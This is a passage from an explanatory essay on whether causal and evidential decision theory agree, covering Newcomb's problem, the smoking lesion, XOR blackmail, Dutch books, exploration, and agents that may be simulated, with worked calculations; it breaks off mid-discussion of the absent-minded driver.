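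This version also replaces the minimum probability with a continuity condition. A fixed procedure turns the agent's beliefs into a mixed strategy, and a small change in the beliefs produces only a small change in the strategy. The procedure must favour the better act whenever the expected utilities differ by more than some small margin. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is at least one strategy that the procedure selects when the agent believes it will follow that strategy.

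The act can still be evidence about the strategy, but only weakly, because any two strategies the agent considers possible give an act probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The difference between the expected utilities under EDT and CDT goes to zero as ε shrinks. A particular EDT procedure and a particular CDT procedure need not have similar stable strategies, but for any stable strategy in the exact theorem, one can construct procedures of both kinds that come close to it.

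For Newcomb's problem, the bound implies that the probability of a full box can differ between the two acts by at most about ε. One-boxing is better under EDT only if this difference is more than 0.001, because $1,000 is 0.001 of $1 million. An EDT agent that knows its action probabilities to within 0.001 therefore takes both boxes, however sensitive the predictor is to its strategy (own calculation). Few people know their own action probabilities this precisely, but less precision would be enough if small differences in strategy made little difference to the prediction.

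### Beliefs in place of a mixed strategy

The theorem has a third version for agents that do not randomise. Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob, and each is fairly good at predicting the other. If Alice expects to play rock, she expects Bob to play paper, so she switches to scissors. But then she expects Bob to play rock, so she switches again, and this continues until time runs out. Although she never randomises, this reasoning keeps her from becoming certain of her own move.

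In this version, D stands for the agent's beliefs about what it will do. The arrow from D to A is now deterministic, because the agent's procedure takes these beliefs and returns the act with the highest expected utility. The agent knows D only approximately. If Alice had to know her own beliefs about her move exactly, she might never finish reasoning.

The procedure can switch from one act to another at a sharp threshold, so the act may reveal which side of the threshold the agent's beliefs are on. This matters little if D varies continuously with its causes, because the causes must then be nearly the same on both sides. If a tiny difference in belief corresponded to a large difference in the causes, the act could still be strong evidence about them, and the argument would fail.

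This version removes the implausible trust in randomisation, but it is more of a sketch than a proof. With a deterministic arrow, every act except the chosen one can have probability zero, and EDT has no conditional expectation for acts with probability zero. A full proof would need a rule for how the agent should evaluate such acts.

### Whether deliberation leads to a stable choice

The theorem describes stable strategies but doesn't show that an agent would reach one by deliberating. Brian Skyrms tested the tickle defence by modelling deliberation as a process, and found that an evidential agent can get stuck. As Huttegger presents it, the model assumes that the agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. It also assumes that as the agent becomes certain of either act, the difference between the probabilities of a full box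 given each act shrinks continuously to zero.

Suppose that this difference equals 3.92x(1 − x), where x is the probability that the agent takes both boxes. It is then largest, at 0.98, when the agent is undecided (x = 0.5). One-boxing looks better while the difference is above 0.001, so an undecided agent moves towards one box. Deliberation stops when x has fallen to about 0.026%, where the two acts are equally good. The agent becomes certain of two-boxing, the outcome Eells wanted, only if it starts more than about 99.97% confident that it will take both boxes (own calculation).

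Eells replied with a model in which an urgency to decide pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds a new element to EDT, because urgency is not part of the agent's preferences over outcomes. He instead changes the assumption about evidence, so that the probabilities of a full box given each act move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever the agent is inclined to do, and stay equal once they meet. An agent may lean towards one box for a while, but two-boxing becomes better as the correlation fades. In the simplest case, where the two probabilities add up to 1, the agent becomes certain of two-boxing from almost every starting point.

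Huttegger's model shows that the tickle defence is coherent as an account of deliberation, but it assumes that deliberation removes the correlation. Huttegger accepts that the two rules can still conflict if agents expect not to be fully effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes the case of a predictor who knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does, which is how many people would describe Newcomb's predictor.

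### Agents that lack self-knowledge

The smoking gene case, in which EDT seems to advise against smoking, is the usual test of what happens without self-knowledge. It is also called the smoking lesion because the common cause is often a genetic lesion, as in *Smoking Lesion*.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* objects that the problem is ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if they all followed EDT, none of them would smoke and there would be no correlation. The post therefore constructs a case in which EDT agents behave differently from one another. Half of a population of robots love smoking and half do not, and a hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not. Each robot uses its utility function to calculate the value of its acts, but the part of it that holds its beliefs has no access to that function, so the robot can learn what it likes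 only from what it does.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Every robot has at least a tiny minimum probability of smoking. Under EDT, smoke-lovers settle at about one and a half times that minimum. If they smoked freely, smoking would be a sign of imminent destruction and they would stop, but if they smoked as rarely as the other robots, it would be no sign at all and they would start. At the rate where they settle, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, against 50% for one that abstains, and both acts are worth −50 to a smoke-lover (own calculation). Under CDT, smoke-lovers smoke and gain 10, since the hunter will come for them anyway.

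The robot's utility function is an unobserved parent of its act, so the example fits the observed-parents result. It also supports a modest argument for CDT. If an agent could condition on every input to its decision, the causal and evidential rules would agree. When it can't, CDT cuts the connections that conditioning on those inputs would have screened off.

A reader's comment on the post reverses the example. Suppose a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is about to destroy it, and −90 if not, because smoking makes it ill later. Abstaining is worth 0. Other robots get −100 from smoking and never choose it. A smoke-loving EDT robot infers from its smoking that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed, so it smokes and gets 10. A CDT robot gives each type a probability of one half, values smoking at −40, and abstains. Another reader defends the CDT robot, arguing that smoking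 is too risky given what the robot knows.

The first commenter attributes the problem to an inconsistency in the robots' calculation, which uses the probabilities of an agent unsure of its type but the utilities of a particular type. If the robots also averaged over the two utility functions, both types would calculate the same values and act alike, so a robot's act would not be evidence of its type. In the original example, smoking would then be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, and EDT and CDT would both recommend smoking (own calculation). The robots' case is therefore weaker evidence against EDT than it first appears, because it depends on the odd assumption that a robot uses its type's utilities without knowing its type.

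*Smoking Lesion Steelman* concedes that the robots are badly designed. A defender of the theorem can add that agents can acquire the self-knowledge it requires by examining their own source code, learning from experience how they behave, or looking explicitly for a choice that is stable once they know about it. Many causal decision theorists would also find it hard to reject ratifiability, because they rely on it in cases like Death in Damascus. Isaac Levi would still reject it, because he thinks an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating.

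These replies make the theorem's assumptions reasonable for an ideal agent, but they don't address the complaint that decision theory should also guide agents who know themselves poorly. The calculations above make this complaint more pressing, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong about one's type is enough to change what EDT recommends. Some problems, such as XOR blackmail, also don't fit the theorem's framework.

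### Conditional causal decision theory

EDT and a causal theory can also agree because the causal theory gives way. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this happens to a theory that Dorothy Edgington proposed in 2011. She wanted a causal theory that would also handle cases like Andy Egan's button, where the act reveals something about its likely consequences. Her theory weights each possible consequence C of an act A by the probability, given the act, that A causally influences C:

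Value of A = Σ P(A causes C | A) · U(C), summed over the consequences C

Mohajeri applies this formula to the smoking lesion, with a 60% chance of cancer for smokers and 20% for those who quit. The utilities are:

| | Cancer and a short life | No cancer and a long life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | 11 |
| Quit | 0 | 10 |

Smoking causes the pleasure of smoking but not the short life. Mohajeri therefore counts it as a causal influence on the whole outcome "short life with the joy of smoking", which makes the weights the ordinary conditional probabilities. Smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the theory recommends quitting, as EDT does. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever the probability of cancer (own calculation).

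Edgington claimed that her theory recommends smoking. Her calculation considered only whether smoking shortens life, and gave smoking a value of 11 and quitting a value of 0. Mohajeri points out that these values depend on which part of the outcome one picks. In correspondence, Edgington agreed that this was not a proper way to average the outcomes, and hoped someone could find a proper method consistent with the rest of her paper.

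In the general argument, Mohajeri describes every outcome in enough detail to include something the act causes. The argument needs two assumptions about causation. The first is that if A causes C and A occurs, then C occurs. The second is that if A causes part of C, and both A and C occur, then A causes C. It follows that P(A causes C | A) equals P(C | A), so the formula is the same as EDT's.

The assumption about parts is questionable. Lighting a candle during a thunderstorm causes the candlelight, but it would be odd to say it causes "candlelight and thunder". Mohajeri has another argument that doesn't need this assumption. The probability that A causes C can never exceed the probability of C, given A. EDT's weights add up to 1, so if any of Edgington's weights were lower, hers would add up to less than 1 and the result would not be an average. Edgington's theory therefore gives either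 the same values as EDT or no proper expected value. The latter may happen for an act that might have no influence on anything.

In Newcomb's problem, Edgington's formula gives EDT's usual expected values, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, because taking the box helps cause the agent to have the million (own calculation). Edgington's formula and EDT therefore agree on one-boxing, whereas for agents that meet the conditions of the mixed-strategy theorem, the causal and evidential rules agree on two-boxing. Mohajeri's argument does not affect standard CDT, which does not condition on the act.

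## Problems in which the equivalence fails

Abram Demski proved the theorem for mixed strategies. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, he calls implementability the theorem's shakiest assumption but still defends it, arguing that an agent that learns by experiment can discover only the causal links that its own randomisation reveals.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem a thousand times, choosing by coin toss each time, and the predictor foresees 99% of the tosses. The agent will find a full box in about 99% of the one-box rounds and 1% of the two-box rounds. Researchers would normally conclude from such results in a drug trial that the drug worked, so by the same reasoning the agent draws an arrow from its act to the content of the box. CDT then recommends one box, as EDT does (own example). The agent might still notice that someone sealed the box before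 each toss, but randomising does not provide that evidence.

A reader of the post objected with a case in which two copies of a deterministic agent are far apart and have the same information. Their acts match perfectly, but two acts cannot each be an effect of the other. Demski replied that by CDT he means a version with logical causation, in which an agent controls what its copy does. Each copy can then draw a graph in which the other's act is an effect of its own, and both rules recommend cooperation. But no acyclic graph can contain both arrows, so the two copies have to use different graphs of the same situation.

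Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposes a more general principle, that experience should not keep correcting an agent's causal expectations in the same direction. His example is a game in which the agent picks heads or tails and an opponent, who sees the pick, always makes it lose. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The CDT agent treats the winning side as already fixed, so it favours whichever side it least expects itself to pick. Its expectation for each side settles at 1/2, although it always gets 0. If it could decline to play for a sure 1/4, it would go on playing. (Demski's text attributes this mistake to the EDT agent, apparently by a slip.)

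The example is a little unfair to CDT. Since the opponent sees the pick, any ordinary causal graph has an arrow from the pick to the opponent's reply, and CDT then also gives an expected value of 0. The conflict arises only if the opponent predicts the pick, as Death does in the Damascus case.

### A Dutch book against CDT

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, also by Demski, constructs one for the man in Damascus. Death never errs, and the man is equally likely to stay or leave, so under CDT he assigns a probability of 0.5 to surviving in either city.

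1. While choosing a city, he may also buy a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. CDT values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he buys it.
2. Just after he has chosen, a bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. His choice is now ordinary evidence about where Death is, so he expects to die and accepts.
3. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he has lost 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

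He may foresee the second deal and still buy the ticket. The bookmaker will offer that deal in any case, and he knows he will accept it.

Demski later replaced this with a more general version, which works for any act that has positive probability and different expected utilities under CDT and EDT. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if a CDT agent takes one box with probability 1% and the predictor is right 99% of the time for each act, the opaque box is full with probability 1.98%. One-boxing then has an expected value of $19,800 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT (own calculation).

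1. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker sells it a ticket for $2. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays its winnings minus $19,800. Otherwise the ticket is void. The agent is not yet choosing, so it uses ordinary conditional probabilities and values the ticket at 0.01 × $970,200 = $9,702.
2. As the agent decides, the bookmaker offers $1 for the ticket. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket is void. If it takes one, its causal expectation of its winnings is $19,800, which makes the ticket worth nothing. It sells either way.
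3. The agent has paid $2 and received $1, whichever act it performs.

The main reply is that a CDT agent can work out what it will do. It then gives one-boxing probability zero and will not pay anything for the ticket. That leaves only the act it does perform, which already has the same value under both rules. Demski accepts that his argument does not work for acts of probability zero. The argument also weakens as an act becomes less likely. If the agent takes one box once in a million times, the ticket is worth about 98 cents to it (own calculation).

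Forced exploration does not repair the argument. Suppose the agent always intends to take both boxes and sell the ticket, but a random fault sometimes makes it take one box instead. In those rounds it still holds the ticket, which pays $970,200 on average, so the agent has no sure loss. The argument therefore works only if the agent is undecided when it buys the ticket. Many real agents are, but it is less clear that an ideal one would be.

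Bets may also alter the problem. In a reader's example, an agent will almost certainly take the left of two paths, and taking the right one is a sign that a cosmic ray has damaged the agent. A bet big enough to make the right path attractive also stops that choice from being a sign of damage. Demski responds by making the bets too small to affect the choice.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an argument of the same kind. In its first scenario, CDT recommends a single choice that loses money in expectation, and the paper then extends this scenario to a Dutch book over time. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) combines two Dutch books to cover causal decision theorists on both sides of a dispute about memory loss. It attributes the problem to CDT letting outcomes that the agent knows are impossible affect its choice.

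A causal decision theorist can deny that acts are evidence about the past. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, notes that some philosophers think deliberating agents should not treat their acts as such evidence. The two expectations would then be equal, and the bookmaker would have no difference to exploit. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, questions how much such losses prove, since for almost any two theories there are some cases where one does better on average and others where the other does. He describes a case with several choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. So the Dutch book gives some reason to want the two expectations to agree, but it is weak evidence about which of them should change.

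### XOR blackmail

An honest predictor who is never wrong learns whether a disaster costing the agent $1,000,000 has happened. The predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The predictor explains this rule in the letter. "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".

An agent that has received the letter can infer that there was no disaster if it pays, and that there was one if it refuses. An EDT agent therefore pays, since it expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot undo a disaster and only adds $1,000 to the loss.

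Suppose the risk of disaster is 1%. Both kinds of agent lose $10,000 on average to the disaster. An agent that would pay also gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, and so loses another $990 on average.

| | When the letter comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No disaster (99%) | $10,990 |
| Agent that would refuse | Disaster (1%) | $10,000 |

The following calculations are our own. The argument from wealth depends on which people are counted. Among people who receive letters, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. Among everyone, refusers do better because they rarely receive the letter and paying does not prevent any losses.

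Soares and Fallenstein gave an earlier version with larger sums. An AI system trading on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can read its source code demands $100 million under the same rule. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $600,000 (own calculation).

### Drawing the network

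In *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Demski (2017) found XOR blackmail hard to draw as a causal network because the letter seems to be both a parent and a child of the act. The agent pays only if it gets the letter, and the predictor sends the letter only after considering whether the agent would pay. Demski tried adding a copy of the act to represent the predictor's simulation, but the copy had to match the real act perfectly, and he could not see how to ensure this without in effect cutting the act's other parents.

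He found a graph once he accepted that CDT cannot reason as if its act stopped the letter from coming. It has five variables:

- The response is what the agent does if it sees the letter. It has no parents.
- The disaster has no parents either.
- The letter has the response and the disaster as parents. It comes if exactly one of them is positive.
- The act has the response and the letter as parents. If the letter comes, the act copies the response. If not, the agent pays nothing.
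- The utility depends on the act and the disaster.

In arrows:

response → letter ← disaster

response → act ← letter

act → utility ← disaster

The earlier difficulty disappears because the response is a fact about what the agent would do, whether or not a letter comes. The agent's real act matches that response only when there is a letter. Demski describes the response as an abstract mathematical fact. A reader pointed out that an earlier state of the agent would work equally well, and Demski agreed that the structure is the same, so an agent using CDT can refuse without logical causation.

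### Why self-knowledge does not help

EDT needs every act to have some chance of occurring, so suppose that in 1% of cases an exploration step reverses the response the agent would otherwise give. The predictor never errs, so it foresees this step too. Two arrows now lead into the response:

policy → response ← exploration step

The agent knows its policy and has seen the letter, but it does not know whether it is about to explore. That leaves a back-door path open:

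act ← response → letter ← disaster

Neither the response nor the letter blocks the path, because the response is unobserved and the letter is a collider that the agent has observed. If we leave the response out of the graph, the exploration step has arrows directly to the act and the letter. The exploration step is then an unobserved parent of the act that also influences the letter, which implementability forbids.

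Take an agent that knows it has a policy of refusing. With a 1% risk of disaster, a letter can reach it in two ways, and each has a probability of 0.99%: either a disaster has happened and it will refuse as planned, or there is no disaster and it will explore and pay. Given the letter, the disaster has a probability of 50%. These are the expected utilities (own calculation):

| Given the letter | Pay | Refuse |
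|---|---|---|
| EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| CDT | −$501,000 | −$500,000 |

EDT calculates the same figures whatever policy the agent knows it has. Its only stable strategy is to pay as often as the exploration step allows, while CDT's is to refuse as often as possible. Both strategies are ratifiable, so requiring ratifiability does not make the two theories agree.

The two rules disagree only if the predictor foresees the exploration. If it considers only what the agent intends, an agent that intends to refuse gets the letter only after a disaster, so paying by accident is not evidence that no disaster has happened. Refusing then costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,001,000 under both rules, and an intention to pay is not stable under either (own calculation).

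Philosophers had already seen how slips could undermine the tickle defence. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner might choose one act and accidentally do the other. The twins' slips are correlated and do not come from their beliefs, desires or deliberation, so each prisoner's act is evidence about what the other does, however well he knows his own mind.

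Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober replied that an agent should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. If an agent doesn't, they argued, standards of rational choice apply less well to its problem, so EDT's failure there matters less. Armendt doubts that these standards apply by degrees. In his view, they apply as long as deliberation can still affect what the agent does.

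XOR blackmail is a hard case for this reply. An agent that intends to refuse and explores only 1% of the time still pays in half of the cases where it gets the letter (own calculation). Eells and Sober could say that such an agent has little control over its act, but it lacks control because of an exploration step added so that EDT could give an answer at all.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "managing the news", but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Each time John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well, and the captors then erase his memory. John knows that he always decides the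 same way.

If John sees red and does not pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he has already rigged, so the red light is weaker evidence and his credence is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore tells him to pay, though paying only makes the bad news less informative. The example depends on a disputed view of what John should believe when he does not know which round it is. Isaacs and Levinstein also concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict. XOR blackmail is harder for a defender of EDT in that respect, because ratifiability makes no difference there when the predictor foresees the exploration.

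### Acts with probability zero

EDT cannot evaluate an act with probability zero, because conditioning on it would mean dividing zero by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this can happen even in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where EDT recommends taking one box unless the agent is already certain that it will take both.

With a perfect predictor, every agent faces this problem in the transparent version. Only an agent that will leave the $1,000 ever sees a full box, so taking both boxes after seeing a full one has probability zero. (Demski's discussion of this case says "one-boxing" instead of "two-boxing", apparently by mistake.) Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000, but the value of taking both is undefined, so the two can't be compared. CDT avoids this problem because the network still gives a payoff of $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when one is full. CDT recommends taking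 both, so a CDT agent never sees the full box.

Exploration is the usual remedy, but it fails here if the predictor foresees the exploration step. The predictor then leaves the box empty in exactly those rounds in which the agent would explore by taking both boxes, so exploration never produces a case in which the agent takes both boxes when that box is full.

Another remedy is to take a limit. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* describes a version of EDT, proposed by Jessica Taylor, that learns from an endless series of agents who explore less and less. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain to take the $10. Each agent in the series sometimes takes the $5 and gets $5, so the expected payoff of taking the $5 is $5 in the limit. The final agent can use this value without ever exploring. Demski used such limits to remove the minimum probability from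 his theorem.

Taking limits does not help with these two problems. In transparent Newcomb, every agent in the series has zero probability of seeing a full box and taking both, so the expected value of doing so is undefined at every step and has no limit. One could instead let the predictor's accuracy approach 100%, but taking both boxes after seeing a full one is then worth $1,001,000 at every step, so EDT would take both. In XOR blackmail the limit exists, but EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000 at every rate of exploration, so the final agent still pays (own calculation).

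The agent cannot learn the missing value either. If it sees a full box only when it is going to take one box, it never finds out what happens when it sees a full box and takes both. If it initially believes that taking both would be a catastrophe, it takes one box and wins the million every time. If it expects taking both to be wonderful, the predictor stops filling the box. The agent never gets evidence against its belief in either case. Demski calls this a major caveat to his arguments from learning and betting, since both apply only to acts that the agent keeps performing.

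### The defects of exploration

The resulting estimates may be misleading even if exploration gives every act a positive probability. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to Demski that the consequences of an act often depend on why the agent performed it. If an agent defects against someone because of a random exploration step, that person may forgive the agent and cooperate next time. The agent then learns that defection is harmless, although deliberate defection is not.

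Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray example shows the opposite error, in which an agent avoids its best act. The left path is worth 0, the right path is worth 10, and damage from a cosmic ray is worth −1,000. An agent that almost always goes left goes right once in a million times because a ray has hit it, and once in a billion times because it is exploring. If it goes right, a ray has almost certainly hit it, so EDT values the right path at about −989 (own calculation, with the probabilities from a reply in *Dutch-Booking CDT*), and the agent keeps going left even though going right would not cause a ray to hit it.

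Some agents explore by a "chicken rule" instead of at random. If such an agent is more than, say, 99% sure that it will perform an act, it does something else. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that sees a full box ought to be certain that it will take one box, and the rule then makes it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent does not get the million.

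The same rule can make an agent refuse to pay in XOR blackmail for an equally strange reason, which is that the agent is almost sure it will pay. Suppose the disaster happens once in a million times. If the agent would respond by paying in even 1% of cases, nearly every letter would come from those cases, so an agent that saw one would be about 99.99% sure that it was going to pay (own calculation). The chicken rule would then make it refuse, so it ends up paying less than 1% of the time, which is good for it.

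Exploring can also be too dangerous. In Demski's scary door problem, there is some chance that doors of a certain shade of red hide monsters who will destroy the universe if disturbed, and the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that explores at random will eventually do so, while one that never opens such a door may be needlessly giving up something valuable. Taking limits avoids needless exploration where reasoning is enough, as with the $5 and the $10, but an agent can't learn what is behind the door by reasoning alone.

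### What Demski withdrew

Demski began in 2017 by claiming, as he summarises it in *CDT=EDT?*, that CDT and EDT were the same theory in the cases that should matter most. By November of that year, XOR blackmail had made him much less optimistic, because its predictor violates implementability in a way that does not seem unfair. In 2018 he still hoped to set the problem aside. The predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a letter that may never be sent, so he thought the agent should either choose its response without updating on the letter or doubt its senses.

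In January 2019 he stopped claiming that the equivalence was the right general account. He had concluded from Transparent Newcomb that an agent should sometimes doubt what it sees, because it might be in the predictor's simulation. Once he allowed that doubt in cases where an act has probability zero, he saw no good reason to exclude it elsewhere. He now thought his networks had produced the equivalence partly by making agents certain of their observations. He later withdrew his support for the line of research he had proposed in its place, but stood by most of the specific observations.

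He kept a weaker claim, concluding from his later version of the Dutch book that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act it might really perform. He no longer treats this as a reason to prefer EDT, and he came to see it as an advantage of a causal theory that it can still assign values to acts that have no chance of occurring.

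## A model for agents that may be simulated

When Demski gave up his equivalence in 2019, he turned to a model that Jessica Taylor had proposed three years earlier. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, describes an agent that may act several times without knowing which occasion it is facing. One of these occasions can be a predictor's simulation of the agent, so the agent can be unsure whether it is being simulated, a possibility that Demski's networks excluded. "UDT" in the title is updateless decision theory, which follows the ex ante optimal policy. Taylor proves that this policy also satisfies CDT if the agent weights each occasion by the number of times it expects that occasion to occur.

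### The environment

A memoryless Cartesian environment has these parts:

- a set of states, including an initial state and some terminal states
- a set of actions, and for each action a and state s the probability T(s′ | s, a) that a leads from s to s′
- a set of observations, and a rule that fixes what the agent sees in each state
- a utility for each terminal state

In each round, the agent makes an observation and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Rounds continue until the environment reaches a terminal state. The agent has no memory, so its policy π(a | o) gives the probability of each action a given only the current observation o. Taylor assumes that the expected number of rounds is finite for every policy.

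"Cartesian" refers to Descartes's separation of mind and world. In a Cartesian model, the environment influences the agent only through the agent's observations, and the agent influences the environment only through its actions. The modeler has to decide beforehand what counts as the agent. In Newcomb's problem, Taylor separates the predictor's simulation of the agent from the rest of the predictor and treats it as one more occasion on which the agent acts. The simulated agent and the real one see the same thing, so the same policy governs both, which makes the prediction match the choice. The lack of memory matters because an agent that remembered being simulated would know it was now facing the real boxes.

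### Weights and values

Three quantities describe how a policy does in such an environment. All of them depend on the policy π.

- V(s) is the expected utility from state s onwards if the agent follows π.
- Q(s, a) is the expected utility if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π on every other occasion. It equals Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′.
- F(s) is the expected number of times that state s occurs.

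An agent that observes o may be in any state that produces o. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it gives each of these states a weight of F(s). Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. Taylor leaves out the division, which does not affect the comparison between actions and avoids dividing by zero when a policy never leads to the observation.

A policy satisfies CDT with SIA weights if it meets the following condition for every observation o. If π(a | o) is above zero, then a has the highest value, among all actions, of

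Σ F(s) · Q(s, a), summed over the states s in which the agent observes o

The causal part of this condition is in Q, where the agent supposes that it changes its action on this one occasion but keeps its policy on all others, even those that look identical. Like ratifiability, the condition tests a given policy, because the agent needs a policy before it can work out F and Q. A policy that passes is stable, meaning an agent following it has no reason to deviate.

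### The theorem and its proof

Taylor proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. For the proof, let π be a policy that sometimes chooses a on seeing o, and let b be another action. Moving a small probability ε from a to b when the agent sees o gives a new policy.

1. If the agent made this change on a single visit to state s, its expected utility from there would change by ε · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].
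2. The new policy applies on every visit to every state that produces o. Changes on two visits in the same run can affect each other, but such interactions contribute only terms in ε² or higher powers, which are negligible when ε is small. The separate effects therefore simply add up.
3. State s occurs F(s) times on average, so the ex ante expected utility changes by about ε · Σ F(s) · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].
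4. If π fails the test, this sum is positive for some o, a and b. A small enough change then improves the policy, so π was not optimal.

The proof also shows why these weights suit CDT. A causal agent considers one deviation at a time, and a tiny change of policy is approximately a collection of single deviations, whose number SIA accounts for.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, had already proved a version of this result for forgetful decision-makers. According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that a policy is stable if and only if a small shift towards any one action has no first-order benefit ex ante.

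### Newcomb's problem with one simulation

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent once and fills the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent takes only that box. Let q be the probability that the agent's policy assigns to one-boxing. The agent has the same observation in three states (own calculation).

| State | Expected number of occurrences | Gain from one-boxing in this state |
|---|---|---|
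| Simulation | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Real choice, box full | q | −$1,000 |
| Real choice, box empty | 1 − q | −$1,000 |

The expected number of occasions is two, one simulated and one real, so the agent gives each a probability of one half. One-boxing is better by

($1,000,000 − $1,000) / 2 = $499,500

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the same figure for the advantage of taking one box. This advantage does not depend on q, so always taking one box is the only stable policy. The ex ante expected utility is 1,000 + 999,000q dollars, and its slope of 999,000 is the advantage before dividing by two (own calculation).

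This agent treats its act only as a possible cause of the prediction, never as evidence. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, because the model attaches utility only to the final outcome.

### Transparent Newcomb and the counterfactual mugging

In the transparent problem, let the predictor show its simulation a full box, and let q be the probability of one-boxing on seeing one. If the simulated agent takes both boxes, the real agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000. In dollars, the ex ante expected utility is (own calculation, as are the other figures for this case)

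q · [1,000,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)] + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 1,000,000q − 1,000q²

The slope of this expression is 1,000,000 − 2,000q. The agent can reach the same number from inside the problem. An agent that sees a full box could be in either of two states:

- The simulation occurs once. One-boxing there means that the real agent faces a full box, worth 1,001,000 − 1,000q, instead of an empty one, worth 1,000. The gain is 1,000,000 − 1,000q.
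- The real choice with a full box occurs q times on average. One-boxing there loses 1,000, which contributes −1,000q.

The sum is 1,000,000 − 2,000q, which equals the slope. It is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so taking one box is the only stable response to a full box.

The probability that an agent who sees a full box is real depends on the agent's own policy and equals q / (1 + q). An agent that always takes one box assigns probability one half to being real, and finds one-boxing better by $499,000. An agent that always takes both boxes can be sure that it is in the simulation, because its real version never sees a full box.

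This removes EDT's earlier difficulty with a perfect predictor, because the simulated agent always sees a full box and can therefore compare both acts. An agent with q = 1 never sees an empty box, so the weights for that observation are all zero and any response to it passes the test.

In the counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor simulates the agent hearing "tails" only when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be simulated or real, so paying is better by ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same advantage it has before the toss (own calculation).

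### The absent-minded driver

The same structure can arise without any predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

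Suppose first that he cannot randomise. Then he can never get home, so his best plan is to continue at every exit and sleep in the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences have not changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

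Randomising gives him a better plan but does not immediately remove the conflict. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With that plan the first exit occurs once and the second two-thirds of the time on average, so at an exit he is 60% confident that it is the first. Suppose he keeps this belief and chooses a new value of p for the rest of the journey. The expected payoff is

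0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3, so he again abandons his plan. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to leave with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19 (own calculation of the payoff).

In this review the driver assumes that his new choice will also apply at any later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein get a different result if he changes only what he does now and expects to follow the old plan if he has to choose again. With p = 2/3, reaching the second exit is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, so the two actions have these values:

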